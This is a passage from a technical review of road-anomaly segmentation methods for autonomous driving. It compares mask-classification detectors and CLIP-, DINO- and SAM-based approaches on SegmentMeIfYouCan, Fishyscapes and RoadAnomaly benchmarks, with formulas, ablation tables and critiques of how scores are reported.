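In the first SegmentMeIfYouCan results, from 2021, the best method without outlier data trailed maximized entropy by about 33 points of AP on both tracks. The DOoD paper compares newer methods as of July 2024. The table gives AP followed by FPR95, using the better of DOoD's two segmentation networks where the paper tested both. The last column shows the outlier-trained method with the highest AP:

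| Test set | cDNP | DOoD | Best with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 85.6, 9.8% | 89.1, 8.8% | RbA: 85.4, 6.9% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 88.9, 11.4% | 90.8, 8.4% | RbA: 94.5, 4.6% |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 63.1, 19.3% | 79.3, 6.5% | RPL: 92.5, 0.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 66.2, 27.8% | 64.4, 27.7% | EAM: 81.5, 4.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 72.7, 1.4% | 64.3, 2.6% | RbA: 95.1, 0.1% |

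Detectors trained without outliers now nearly match outlier-trained ones on the large animals and vehicles that dominate RoadAnomaly and the anomaly track. They are still far behind on small road hazards, where the best outlier-trained method leads cDNP by 15 points of AP on Lost and Found and 22 on the obstacle track. The DOoD paper attributes its weak results on small objects to the coarse grid of transformer features, so some of this gap may come from low resolution rather than the lack of outliers.

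Results from methods that classify whole regions support this explanation. Without outlier data, Maskomaly reached an AP of 93.4 on the anomaly track, only about one point below the best outlier-trained method. RbA reached 87.9 on the obstacle track without outliers, which leaves a gap of seven points. However, its FPR95 was 3.3%, compared with 0.1% after training on outliers. On a road that fills 39% of a two-megapixel image, these rates correspond to roughly 27,000 and 800 wrongly flagged pixels.

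## Why does classifying whole regions work better than classifying single pixels?

Maskomaly and RbA both use mask classification, in which a network proposes regions and classifies each one as a whole. The network makes about 100 class decisions per image instead of one per pixel. Most anomaly detectors of this kind build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022.

### How mask classification works

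Mask2Former has three parts. A backbone extracts features from the image, a pixel decoder turns them into a detailed feature for every pixel, and a transformer decoder processes 100 queries. A query is a learned list of numbers that the decoder updates using the image. Each query ends up producing two outputs:

- A soft mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly the pixel belongs to the query's region.
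- A class distribution divides 100% among the known classes and an extra option, "no object".

The network combines these into a score for each known class *k* at each pixel *x*:

$$L_k(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n(k)\,M_n(x)$$

Here *P* is the probability that query *n* assigns to class *k*, and *M* is the value of query *n*'s mask at the pixel. The sum leaves out the "no object" class.

During training, a matching algorithm pairs each class region in the labelled image with the query that fits it best. The remaining queries learn to output "no object", so queries specialize. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) found one dominant query for each known class, even on American street scenes that the network had not trained on. When every query except a class's specialist was switched off, the network segmented most classes about as well as before. Only rare classes such as train, truck and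 bus got worse.

### Why an unknown object can end up without a class

Mask2Former doesn't require the mask values at a pixel to sum to one, although each query's class distribution must. If every mask is close to 0 at a pixel, all 19 class scores there are too. The network can therefore output "none of these", which a pixel-by-pixel network cannot do.

Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, point out that standard pixel-by-pixel training skips void pixels, while mask training penalizes any mask that covers them. A Mask2Former trained only on Cityscapes therefore already learns to treat void regions as "none of these", so methods that use it "without outliers" have a little more help than the label suggests.

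Classifying whole regions also makes the anomaly scores smoother. All pixels in a region share one class distribution, so only the mask values vary from pixel to pixel, and training favors masks that match whole regions.

### Rejected by All

RbA treats each class as a separate yes-or-no classifier. A pixel is anomalous if all of them reject it:

$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh\left(L_k(x)\right)$$

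The tanh function keeps each term below 1. The table shows an invented example with three classes and one query per class. Every query assigns 95% probability to its own class and 5% to "no object", so each class score is 0.95 times the mask value.

| Pixel | Mask values (road, car, sky) | Class scores | MaxLogit | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.98, 0.01, 0 | 0.93, 0.01, 0 | −0.93 | −0.74 |
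| Border between road and car | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.48, 0.48, 0 | −0.48 | −0.88 |
| Crate outside every mask | 0.05, 0.03, 0 | 0.05, 0.03, 0 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Crate partly inside the road mask | 0.60, 0.05, 0 | 0.57, 0.05, 0 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

Both rules rank the first crate's pixel as the most anomalous. MaxLogit ranks the border as more anomalous than the second crate because it uses only one of the border's two medium scores. RbA adds the two scores, so the border's total is high and it ranks as less anomalous than the second crate.

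Nayal and colleagues tested this difference on one network without outlier training. On RoadAnomaly, replacing MaxLogit with RbA raised AP only from 77.3 to 78.5 but reduced FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8%. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, AP rose from 58.5 to 61.0 and FPR95 fell from 22.1% to 10.6%. RbA therefore mainly removes false alarms, while most of the AP comes from the network.

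They also fine-tuned the network with outliers, using objects from just 300 COCO images pasted into Cityscapes scenes. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{outliers}}\max\left(0,\ \alpha-\text{RbA}(x)\right)^2$$

with α set to 5. RbA cannot exceed zero, so this loss keeps pushing down every known class at the outlier pixels. Only the layers that produce the masks and classes from the queries change, which is 0.21% of the network's weights.

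Fine-tuning only part of the network raised AP to 85.4 on RoadAnomaly and 70.8 on Lost and Found, while mIoU on Cityscapes stayed at 82.2%. When Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, mIoU fell to 80.8% and AP on RoadAnomaly was only 76.0.

### Averaging uncertainty over masks

EAM, the method of Grcić and colleagues, computes the uncertainty of each query first and then spreads it over the pixels:

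$$\text{EAM}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} M_n(x)\left(-\max_k P_n(k)\right)$$

At the border in the example, each query assigns 95% probability to its class, and each mask has a value of 0.50. EAM gives −0.95, about the same as in the middle of the road. MaxLogit gives −0.48 because it combines the queries before taking the highest class score.

Both halves of the formula are necessary. On the Lost and Found validation images, EAM reached an AP of 52.0, compared with 30.9 for a score based only on the strongest mask value and 3.5 for one based only on the class confidence of the strongest mask. The number of queries also matters, since AP was only 33.5 with 19 queries, one for each class.

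Training a region classifier on outliers requires no new loss. Grcić and colleagues paste objects into training images and label them void, so the ordinary training loss penalizes any mask that covers them.

### Masks that already respond to anomalies

Ordinary segmentation discards the masks of queries that output "no object". *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) found with four different backbones that some of these masks cover unknown objects, although nobody had trained the networks to do this.

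Maskomaly uses them without retraining the network. It combines two scores:

1. The reject score is 1 minus the highest value of mask times class confidence among the known-class queries. The method sets it close to zero wherever two known-class masks overlap, to suppress borders.
2. The accept score is the highest value of mask times "no object" probability among the queries that respond to anomalies.

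The final score is a weighted average of the reject score (60%) and the accept score (40%). For the crate partly inside the road mask, the reject score is 1 − 0.57, or 0.43. If a special query covers the crate with a mask value of 0.90 and a "no object" probability of 98%, the accept score is 0.88 and the final score rises to 0.61.

Each score alone had an AP of about 45 on RoadAnomaly, and combining them raised it to 63.2. Also treating certain queries that cover ambiguously labelled ground as known raised it to 70.9. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, the reject score with border suppression had an AP of 58.4, compared with 93.4 for the full method.

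That improvement depends on images of anomalies. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose the special queries by measuring how well each query's mask overlapped the anomalies in the benchmark's ten public validation images, and used the same images to choose the ground queries.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* still builds on these two scores. It also fills in the outline of the road mask and looks for gaps, which may be obstacles.

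### Changing the network itself

In *Mask2Anomaly*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) first tested plain Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone, scoring each pixel by 1 minus its largest class score. This gave an AP of only 10.6 on the Lost and Found validation images, so they made three changes.

In Mask2Former, each query attends only to the pixels inside its current mask. This speeds up training, but a query may never attend to an anomaly in the background. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention step that covers the pixels outside the mask.

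**A contrastive loss on outlier masks.** Rai and colleagues pasted COCO objects into street scenes and trained the network to separate the two kinds of pixel. With *s* as the anomaly score, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 & \text{at known pixels}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ 0.75-s)^2 & \text{at outlier pixels}\end{cases}$$

It pushes known pixels towards 0 and outliers above 0.75. The published formula uses *s* − 1 instead of *s*, which is probably a mistake because it would also lower the class scores of known pixels.

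Segmentation researchers divide classes into "things", which are countable, and "stuff", such as sky and vegetation. The last step, refinement, sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts stuff other than road.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mask2Former | 10.6 | 89.4% |
| New attention | 32.4 | 26.0% |
| New attention and refinement | 35.1 | 87.1% |
| New attention and outlier training | 69.0 | 24.1% |
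| All three | 69.4 | 9.5% |

Outlier training accounts for more than half of the gain in AP. Refinement helps only after outlier training. Before it, refinement raised FPR95 from 26.0% to 87.1%, perhaps because the network had labelled some hazards as stuff and refinement erased them. Refinement also assumes that unknown objects lie on the road, so if the network labels a sheep on the verge as vegetation, refinement removes the sheep.

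The choice of outliers seems to matter less here than for DenseHybrid. With two random sets of 300 COCO images, Rai and colleagues measured APs of 92.9 and 92.3 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle validation images, compared with 66.9 and 79.6 for DenseHybrid. Two sets are too few to measure the variation precisely.

### How well do they work with and without outliers?

The table gives AP followed by FPR95 on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan test tracks:

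| Method | Example outliers | Anomalies | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | No | 76.3, 93.9% | 66.9, 17.9% |
| RbA | No | 86.1, 15.9% | 87.8, 3.3% |
| Maskomaly | No | 93.4, 6.9% | Not reported |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7, 14.6% | 93.3, 0.2% |
| RbA | Yes | 90.9, 11.6% | 91.8, 0.5% |
| EAM | Yes | 93.8, 4.1% | 92.9, 0.5% |

The RbA scores come from the current version of the paper. Ackermann and Sakaridis cite an earlier version and give an AP of 94.5 on the anomaly track with outliers. Later comparisons also use this figure.

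EAM appears to gain most from outliers, but Grcić and colleagues also trained the outlier version on extra normal street scenes, adding Mapillary Vistas to Cityscapes. These scenes may account for some of its improvement on unfamiliar roads.

Classifying regions also improves object-level detection. RbA, trained without outliers, had a component F1 of 42.0 on anomalies and 50.4 on obstacles. Maximized entropy, which scores pixels separately and trains on outliers, had 28.7 and 48.5 in the same comparison. But plain Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 reached only 15.3 and 4.8, so classifying regions does not guarantee a high component F1.

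### Is it the regions or the backbone?

Many of these methods use Swin, a transformer backbone that is much stronger than the convolutional networks in older detectors. To separate the two effects, Grcić and colleagues trained networks that differed only in whether they classified pixels or masks. None of them used outliers. The table gives AP on the Fishyscapes validation images and mIoU on Cityscapes:

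| Backbone | Classifies | Lost and Found | Static | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 1.3 | 9.0 | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Masks | 20.8 | 36.7 | 79.4% |
| Swin-L | Pixels | 2.5 | 11.5 | 83.2% |
| Swin-L | Masks | 52.0 | 87.3 | 83.5% |

Classifying masks instead of single pixels greatly improved anomaly detection with both backbones but hardly changed mIoU, so better segmentation of the known classes cannot explain the gain. The stronger backbone helped much more with mask classification than with pixel classification.

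However, the pixel networks are weak baselines. MaxLogit with an older pixel-by-pixel network had an AP of 14.6 on the same Lost and Found images, far above the Swin-L pixel network's 2.5. The benefit of masks on this dataset is therefore probably smaller than 50 points.

On RoadAnomaly, the gain is split more evenly between the backbone and the masks. MaxLogit with a ResNet-101 had an AP of 19.0, the Swin-L pixel network 49.3 and the Swin-L mask network 66.7. By this rough count, about 30 points came from the newer backbone and its training, and 17 from masks.

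Nayal and colleagues varied the backbone of RbA instead:

| Backbone | RoadAnomaly, AP without and with outliers | Lost and Found validation, AP without and with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 (convolutional) | 21.6, 52.0 | 24.8, 44.6 |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 38.1, 61.9 | 30.1, 47.1 |
| MixT (transformer) | 65.7, 78.1 | 40.3, 51.3 |
| MViT (transformer) | 57.2, 73.1 | 47.8, 63.7 |
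| Swin-B (transformer) | 78.5, 85.4 | 61.0, 70.8 |

With convolutional backbones, RbA has little or no advantage over PEBAL, a pixel-level method that also trains on outliers. With a ResNet-101, the two had about the same AP on RoadAnomaly. With a WideResNet-38, PEBAL was 7 points behind RbA on RoadAnomaly but 14 points ahead on Lost and Found. These results come from different papers, and Nayal and colleagues reused their Swin-B training settings, which may not suit the other backbones.

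PEBAL also benefits from the newer network. When Nayal and colleagues trained it on Mask2Former with Swin-B, its AP on RoadAnomaly rose to 79.0. RbA still scored higher, at 85.4, and PEBAL lowered mIoU from 82.3% to 75.3%.

The number of decoder layers also matters. RbA uses one transformer decoder layer instead of Mask2Former's usual nine. More layers improved the outlines of the known classes but worsened both their classification and anomaly detection. This may help explain why MaxLogit had an AP of 77.3 on RoadAnomaly in Nayal and colleagues' network but 66.9 in Grcić and colleagues' network.

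On StreetHazards, Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 58.1 and an open-mIoU of 59.8%, about 28 and 14 points above DenseHybrid. However, Mask2Anomaly also used a Swin backbone, while DenseHybrid used an older convolutional one, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to classifying regions.

### When a known-class mask covers the unknown object

Unknown objects often fall inside known-class masks, although the argument for classifying regions depends on them falling outside. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that over half of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost and Found belonged to a known-class mask.

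Ackermann and Sakaridis assign each pixel to the mask with the highest value there, even if that value is low, so the network may not have been confident about every assignment. Grcić and colleagues looked at the values on the same dataset and found that some anomalous pixels had low values in every mask, as the theory predicts, while many others had a high value in at least one.

Smoothness then becomes a disadvantage. If the road mask covers a whole crate, the whole crate gets a low anomaly score, whereas noisy pixel scores might have flagged part of it. EAM's results on the anomaly track fit this pattern. Without outliers, it had a respectable AP of 76.3 but an FPR95 of 93.9%. At 90% recall, its false positive rate was only about 20%, so the high FPR95 comes from a small share of anomalous pixels with very low anomaly scores. Grcić and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when an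 unknown object resembles a known class.

EAM trained without outliers had an AP of 52.0 on the validation images but only 9.4 on the hidden Lost and Found test. Standardized Max Logits, which scores pixels separately with an older network, had reached 31.1 on the same test. Training on outliers raised EAM's AP to 63.5, but its FPR95 was still 39.2%. Mask2Anomaly had a lower AP (46.0) but a much better FPR95 (4.4%).

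### Turning a score map into whole objects

Ackermann and Sakaridis showed that AP is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose a threshold for a score map. On RoadAnomaly, maximized entropy had a higher AP than Maskomaly (79.7 against 70.9). But Maskomaly's F1 stayed above 60% over a continuous 67% of the threshold range, compared with 25% for maximized entropy.

S2M, short for "score to mask", avoids the pixel threshold altogether. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, add two steps to an existing detector:

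1. An object detector reads the anomaly score map and draws boxes around likely unknown objects. It learns to do this from street scenes with pasted COCO objects.
2. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network, receives the photograph and the boxes and outlines the object in each box. The final mask is the union of these outlines.

Boxes were chosen over points because a point can easily miss the object or land on an unrepresentative part of it. A box can also enclose an object whose score map is broken into fragments.

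Zhao and colleagues compared S2M with RPL, which supplied the score maps. RPL used the best of 100 evenly spaced thresholds for each dataset. The table gives the intersection over union on validation images:

| Dataset | RPL | S2M |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 36.5% | 70.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 15.8% | 30.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 28.7% | 67.6% |
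| RoadAnomaly | 51.0% | 58.5% |

The gain on obstacles looks too large. RPL's AP of 96.9 on those images implies that some threshold gives an overlap above 60% when all pixels are pooled. Either the 100 thresholds were too coarse to include a good one, or Zhao and colleagues averaged the overlap differently. S2M's AP there was lower, at 91.7. On the anomaly images, S2M improved AP from 88.6 to 91.9 and FPR95 from 7.2% to 1.0%.

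S2M also improved on PEBAL's score maps, raising the overlap from 42.4% to 54.5% on anomalies and from 6.7% to 40.8% on obstacles. It increased the time per image from 0.22 to 0.28 seconds on a workstation graphics card.

The result still depends on the boxes. If the detector draws one around a harmless patch of road, SAM will outline something there anyway. S2M also misses objects that are too small or translucent to show up in the score map, because they get no box. Zhao and colleagues show two such cases, where even RPL's best threshold gave an overlap of 0.03% or less.

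## What do models pretrained on web images and text add?

S2M takes its outlines from SAM, a network pretrained on far more images than any street dataset contains. Some other detectors use features from DINOv2, which was trained on photographs alone, and others use CLIP, which was trained on photographs and captions, to compare the scene with written class names. So far, the image features seem to help a great deal, while the gains from text are small or hard to verify.

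### How CLIP and DINOv2 learn

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. It was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors for an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a new image, a user writes a phrase for each option, such as "a photo of a car on a street". CLIP computes the similarity between the image and each phrase, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities.

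DINOv2 learns from images without captions or labels. Training runs two copies of a transformer, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same photograph. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. To match the teacher, the student has to learn features that capture what the crops share, such as the kind of object, more than its position or exact colour.

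### What do the image features contribute?

*SAFe* describes a detector built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It never trains on example outliers.

1. Two frozen DINOv3 networks, a transformer and a convolutional ConvNeXt, compute features for the image.
2. Three normalizing flows, trained only on Cityscapes, estimate how common each feature is among the known classes. The anomaly score is the negative sum of the three rescaled estimates.
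3. SAM 3, a newer version of SAM that also accepts text, divides the image into segments. Every segment receives its average score.
4. SAM 3 finds regions that match "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky". The method gives these regions the lowest score in the image.

The second step is the idea behind embedding density, which had an AP of 0.8 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. SAFe reaches 95.5. An ablation with a single flow and no SAM 3 shows how much the pretraining matters. The scores are averages over RoadAnomaly and the two Fishyscapes validation sets:

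| Network | Pretraining | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 51.9 | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3 | 68.7 | 7.8% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet labels | 27.6 | 36.6% |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | 74.3 | 8.8% |
| ViT-L | DINOv3 | 77.5 | 3.4% |

The two ConvNeXt rows are the cleanest comparison because only the pretraining differs, but the benefit could come from the larger collection of images or from learning without labels. Giving the flow class labels also improved on embedding density, raising AP from 58.0 to 68.7 with the same ConvNeXt features.

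Good pretrained features alone do not guarantee accurate anomaly segmentation. PixOOD, a 2024 detector that relies on frozen DINOv2 features, has an AP of 88.9 on the obstacle track but only 68.9 on the anomaly track, where its FPR95 is 54.3%.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, instead use DINOv2's weights as the starting point for a mask-classifying transformer, which they train on Cityscapes and then freeze. They add a copy of the transformer's last block with new queries for unknown objects. These queries can attend only to patches where the known-class scores leave some doubt.

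Mu and colleagues train this branch partly on Logic-6K, a set of more than 6,000 images in which objects cut from Cityscapes, such as roadside items, are placed in the road. The same camera captured the objects and the street, so a network cannot find the objects by their unfamiliar texture. Adding Logic-6K to the other training data raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1. Mu and colleagues did not test their network without DINOv2 weights, so it is unknown how much those weights contribute. LARAD uses no text and processes 13.8 images per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

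### Aligning the network with class names

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-Anomaly, which adds text to Mask2Anomaly. The aim is to reduce false alarms on ordinary background, such as an oddly coloured tree.

First, the method builds a prompt for each of the 19 known classes from the class name and 16 learned vectors, which replace a hand-written phrase like "a photo of a". CLIP's text encoder then turns each prompt into a single vector.

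A small attention module then learns to move each pixel's features towards the text for its correct class and away from the text for the other 18 classes. A second stage does the same for the queries that produce the masks. The segmentation network and CLIP stay frozen.

For a new image, VL-Anomaly combines three scores for each class *k*:

$$s = 1 - \max_k\left(0.7\,D_k + 0.2\,T_k + 0.1\,I_k\right)$$

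*D* is the network's own confidence, *T* is the similarity between the pixel and the class text, and *I* is CLIP's similarity between the whole photograph and the class text. An invented example shows how text can change the ranking:

| Pixel | *D* | *T* | *I* | Score from *D* alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly coloured tree | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Crate labelled "road" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

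The network alone ranks the tree as more anomalous than the crate. Adding text similarity reverses the order, because the tree still matches "vegetation" while the crate matches "road" poorly.

The whole-photograph score *I* cannot distinguish a crate labelled "road" from the real road around it, because both get the same value.

He and colleagues report this ablation for the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images:

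| Version | AP | FPR95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 46.0 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Simple alignment, hand-written prompts | 60.1 | 13.4% | 8.3 |
| Attention-based alignment | 64.0 | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| Learned prompts | 69.7 | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| Whole-photograph score added | 69.5 | 8.4% | 6.7 |

The apparent gain of more than 23 points is doubtful because the first row is identical to Mask2Anomaly's published result on the hidden test images. On the validation images, Rai and colleagues reported an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5% for their full method, almost the same as VL-Anomaly's results. The later rows are still comparable with one another and suggest that learned prompts work better than hand-written ones.

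The SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison has a similar problem. It lists an AP on the anomaly track of 95.1 for VL-Anomaly and 88.7 for Mask2Anomaly. But 88.7 is Mask2Anomaly's score on the 100 test images, and He and colleagues had labels only for the ten validation images. An earlier paper that shares three authors with theirs gives Mask2Anomaly an AP of 93.1 on the validation images, so the real gain may be about two points on ten images.

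This confusion doesn't arise with RoadAnomaly, which has no separate test set. VL-Anomaly has a slightly worse AP there than Mask2Anomaly (79.2 against 79.7) but a slightly better FPR95 (12.9% against 13.2%).

The earlier paper, *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025), presents MMRAS+, which uses CLIP's text features directly as the weights of an extra classification layer and averages that layer's output with Mask2Anomaly's. Adding text raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 79.7 to 82.5 but left FPR95 at 13.35%. On both SegmentMeIfYouCan validation sets, all the reported MMRAS+ scores match MaxLogit's to two decimal places, so text seems to have made no difference there.

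### Looking for gaps in the road

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* requires no training beyond that of the original Mask2Former. It starts from Maskomaly's score map and adds a search for objects on the road:

1. One of the network's 100 queries consistently covers the road. The method keeps the pixels where that query's mask is above 0.5, traces their outline and fills it in.
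2. Any part of the filled shape that the road mask does not cover is a gap, and possibly an obstacle.
3. The method cuts out each gap as a small picture. CLIP compares it with 19 prompts, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If one known class gets a probability above 80%, the method treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise, it sets the anomaly score there to 0.99.

The search cannot find a crate that the road mask covers completely, because the mask has no gap there. An object at the side of the road may leave a notch in the mask's outline instead of a hole, and filling the outline would not recover the object.

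CLIP's probabilities have the same weakness as an ordinary softmax, since they must sum to one over the prompts provided. Suppose the only prompts are "car", "road" and "person", and a crate's similarities to them are 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so "car" gets 84% and the filter discards the crate. Adding a fourth prompt, "an unexpected object on the road", with a similarity of 0.25 lowers "car" to 5%, and the filter keeps the crate.

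Prompts of this kind are optional in the method. They raised AP on the Lost and Found validation images from 67.4 to 75.0, although FPR95 stayed at 11.2%. On the other four datasets, they changed AP by less than 0.3 points.

The table compares the method, without the optional prompts, with its authors' own run of Maskomaly. Apart from RoadAnomaly, these are validation sets:

| Dataset | Maskomaly, AP and FPR95 | With gaps and CLIP, AP and FPR95 |
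|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2, 35.7% | 67.4, 11.2% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 53.1, 40.9% | 65.4, 31.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 88.5, 2.8% | 93.2, 0.4% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 94.1, 2.8% | 92.8, 2.9% |
| RoadAnomaly | 73.2, 28.9% | 75.3, 28.9% |

The largest gain is on small hazards surrounded by road, as the design would suggest. The paper reports no results for the gap search without CLIP, so the gain could come mostly from geometry. It calls the method lightweight but gives no running time.

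### Text as a pointer to objects and background

*OoDDINO* uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects matching a phrase and is a different model from DINOv2. Simply treating everything outside its boxes as normal lowered the RPL detector's AP on the obstacle validation images from 96.9 to 77.1. Grounding DINO had missed some obstacles and drawn boxes around other things.

The full method gives the box detector three maps of the segmentation network's output and uncertainty, and learns separate thresholds for pixels inside and outside the boxes. This raised AP to 97.7. The ablation does not remove the text, so it gives little evidence of what the text contributes.

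On the hidden obstacle track, combining OoDDINO with RbA raised component F1 from 60.9 to 89.9, but AP only from 91.8 to 94.5. On the anomaly track, AP fell from 90.9 to 85.6.

The ablation in *SAFe* separates text from segments more clearly. It applies SAM 3 to three detectors, including UNO, a 2024 mask classifier trained on example outliers. These are the AP and FPR95 on the Lost and Found validation images:

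| Detector | Without SAM 3 | Scores averaged over segments | Known background also suppressed by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 81.8, 1.3% | 88.7, 2.7% | 89.1, 1.1% |
| PixOOD | 40.6, 8.9% | 66.5, 13.0% | 73.1, 5.2% |
| SAFe | 60.4, 2.5% | 77.2, 6.7% | 81.3, 11.0% |

Most of the AP gain comes from the segments. Text mainly removes false alarms for UNO and PixOOD, but it raises SAFe's FPR95, possibly because SAM 3's "road" region covers a few small hazards, which then get the lowest score in the image.

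SAM 3 also makes the method slow. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on an RTX A6000 graphics card, and three quarters of that time goes to the segments. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 107 metres in 7.7 seconds.

### What are the best scores in late 2026?

Several detectors have passed an AP of 90 on both hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. The table gives AP followed by FPR95:

| Method | Large-scale pretrained model | Example outliers | Anomalies | Obstacles |
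|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | None | Yes | 94.5, 4.6% | 95.1, 0.1% |
| UNO | None | Yes | 96.3, 2.0% | 93.2, 0.2% |
| OoDDINO with RbA | Grounding DINO | Yes | 85.6, 7.7% | 94.5, 0.05% |
| LARAD | DINOv2 | Yes | 96.6, 2.5% | 90.6, 0.07% |
| SAFe | DINOv3 and SAM 3 | No | 95.9, 4.1% | 95.5, 0.04% |

LARAD has the highest published AP on anomalies, and SAFe has the highest on obstacles. Both use models pretrained on web images and text, but they lead the best methods without such models by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. On 100 and 327 images, leads that small are weak evidence that either method is better.

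Without example outliers, Maskomaly had reached 93.4 on the anomaly track and PixOOD 88.9 on the obstacle track. SAFe beats both scores with a single method, so large-scale pretraining seems able to replace example outliers on these tracks.

VL4AD, a 2024 method that scores pixels by their similarity to CLIP's text features, reached 92.9 on anomalies but only 78.7 on obstacles. The text features do not seem to have helped much with small objects either.

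The best Fishyscapes result is harder to identify because papers mix validation and test scores. Mu and colleagues report an AP of 98.0 on Static and 77.8 on Lost and Found for LARAD. Their Lost and Found table lists RbA's validation score next to Mask2Anomaly's test score, so it can't be used to rank the methods. The table also lists UNO's AP as 74.8, probably from the hidden test, compared with 81.8 in the SAFe ablation. Among the validation scores in *SAFe*, UNO with SAM 3 has the highest on Lost and Found, at 89.1.

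Published scores for the same method can differ widely. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD's AP on Lost and Found as 93.6, while *SAFe* lists 40.6. The higher figure may come from scoring only the road. De Martino and colleagues found an even larger gap between road-only and full-frame scores with their faster version of PixOOD.

### Is an object from the web still unknown?

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly been trained on pictures of sheep, sofas and crates, and CLIP has also been trained on the words for them. These objects are unknown only in that they are not among the 19 Cityscapes classes.

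Objects seen only in pretraining, such as sheep, still count as anomalies under Chan and colleagues' definition, which depends on the classes in the training data, since DINOv2 is pretrained without class labels. But many readers take a high score to mean that a detector can find things it has never encountered. A test with sheep no longer supports that conclusion, because the model has probably seen sheep in pretraining.

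Results from whole-image anomaly detection give reason for caution. Vision transformers that had seemed very good at detecting CIFAR images did little better than guessing on species missing from ImageNet-21K.

The test photographs could also be in the pretraining data, since those in the anomaly track come from the web. Fishyscapes Web guards against this by using newly posted pictures of objects, but a model may still have trained on other pictures of the same kinds of object.

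Even before CLIP, pretraining data could overlap with the supposedly unknown objects. Most earlier segmentation networks started from ImageNet, whose standard 1,000 classes include "ram", "studio couch" and "crate". Training on COCO outliers raised a smaller version of the same problem. Web pretraining data is so broad that it is hard to think of an everyday object it doesn't include.

For a vehicle, though, this overlap is an advantage. A human driver who brakes for a sofa on the motorway has also seen sofas before. Sofas are rare on roads but common elsewhere, and a manufacturer has no reason to exclude them from its detector's training data. Pretraining can also help with normal scenes, because web photographs contain gravel, bricks and wet asphalt that Cityscapes lacks. A detector with better features for road surfaces should raise fewer false alarms on them.

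Pretraining also does not specify which objects the detector should flag. SAFe trains its flows only on Cityscapes features, and a sheep gets a high anomaly score because its features are rare in that dataset. But if a developer writes prompts for "sheep" and "crate", those become known classes, and testing the system on them is ordinary recognition. A prompt such as "something unusual in a driving scene" does not name the objects, although CLIP may still associate those words with particular ones.

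The benchmarks still help estimate whether a detector will flag a familiar object that its label list omits. Most objects that fall onto roads are probably of this kind. The benchmarks are weak evidence about objects unlike anything on the web, such as wreckage crushed beyond recognition. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity directly, researchers could pretrain the same network with and without certain kinds of object in its data, then test it on those objects. It would be cheaper to build objects with arbitrary shapes and photograph them on real roads.

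## Which unknown objects are still missed?

A detector can score an AP above 95 on SegmentMeIfYouCan without finding 95% of unknown objects. Large objects dominate the score, the main tracks exclude night and snow, and merging a flock of sheep into one patch does not lower AP.

ISSU, a dataset of Indian road scenes, tests some of these conditions separately. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues labelled all 19 Cityscapes classes as well as the anomalies (*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*). The anomalies lie on the road or within two metres of it and include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. The dataset has 980 test photographs and 1,140 labelled frames from 103 dashcam clips.

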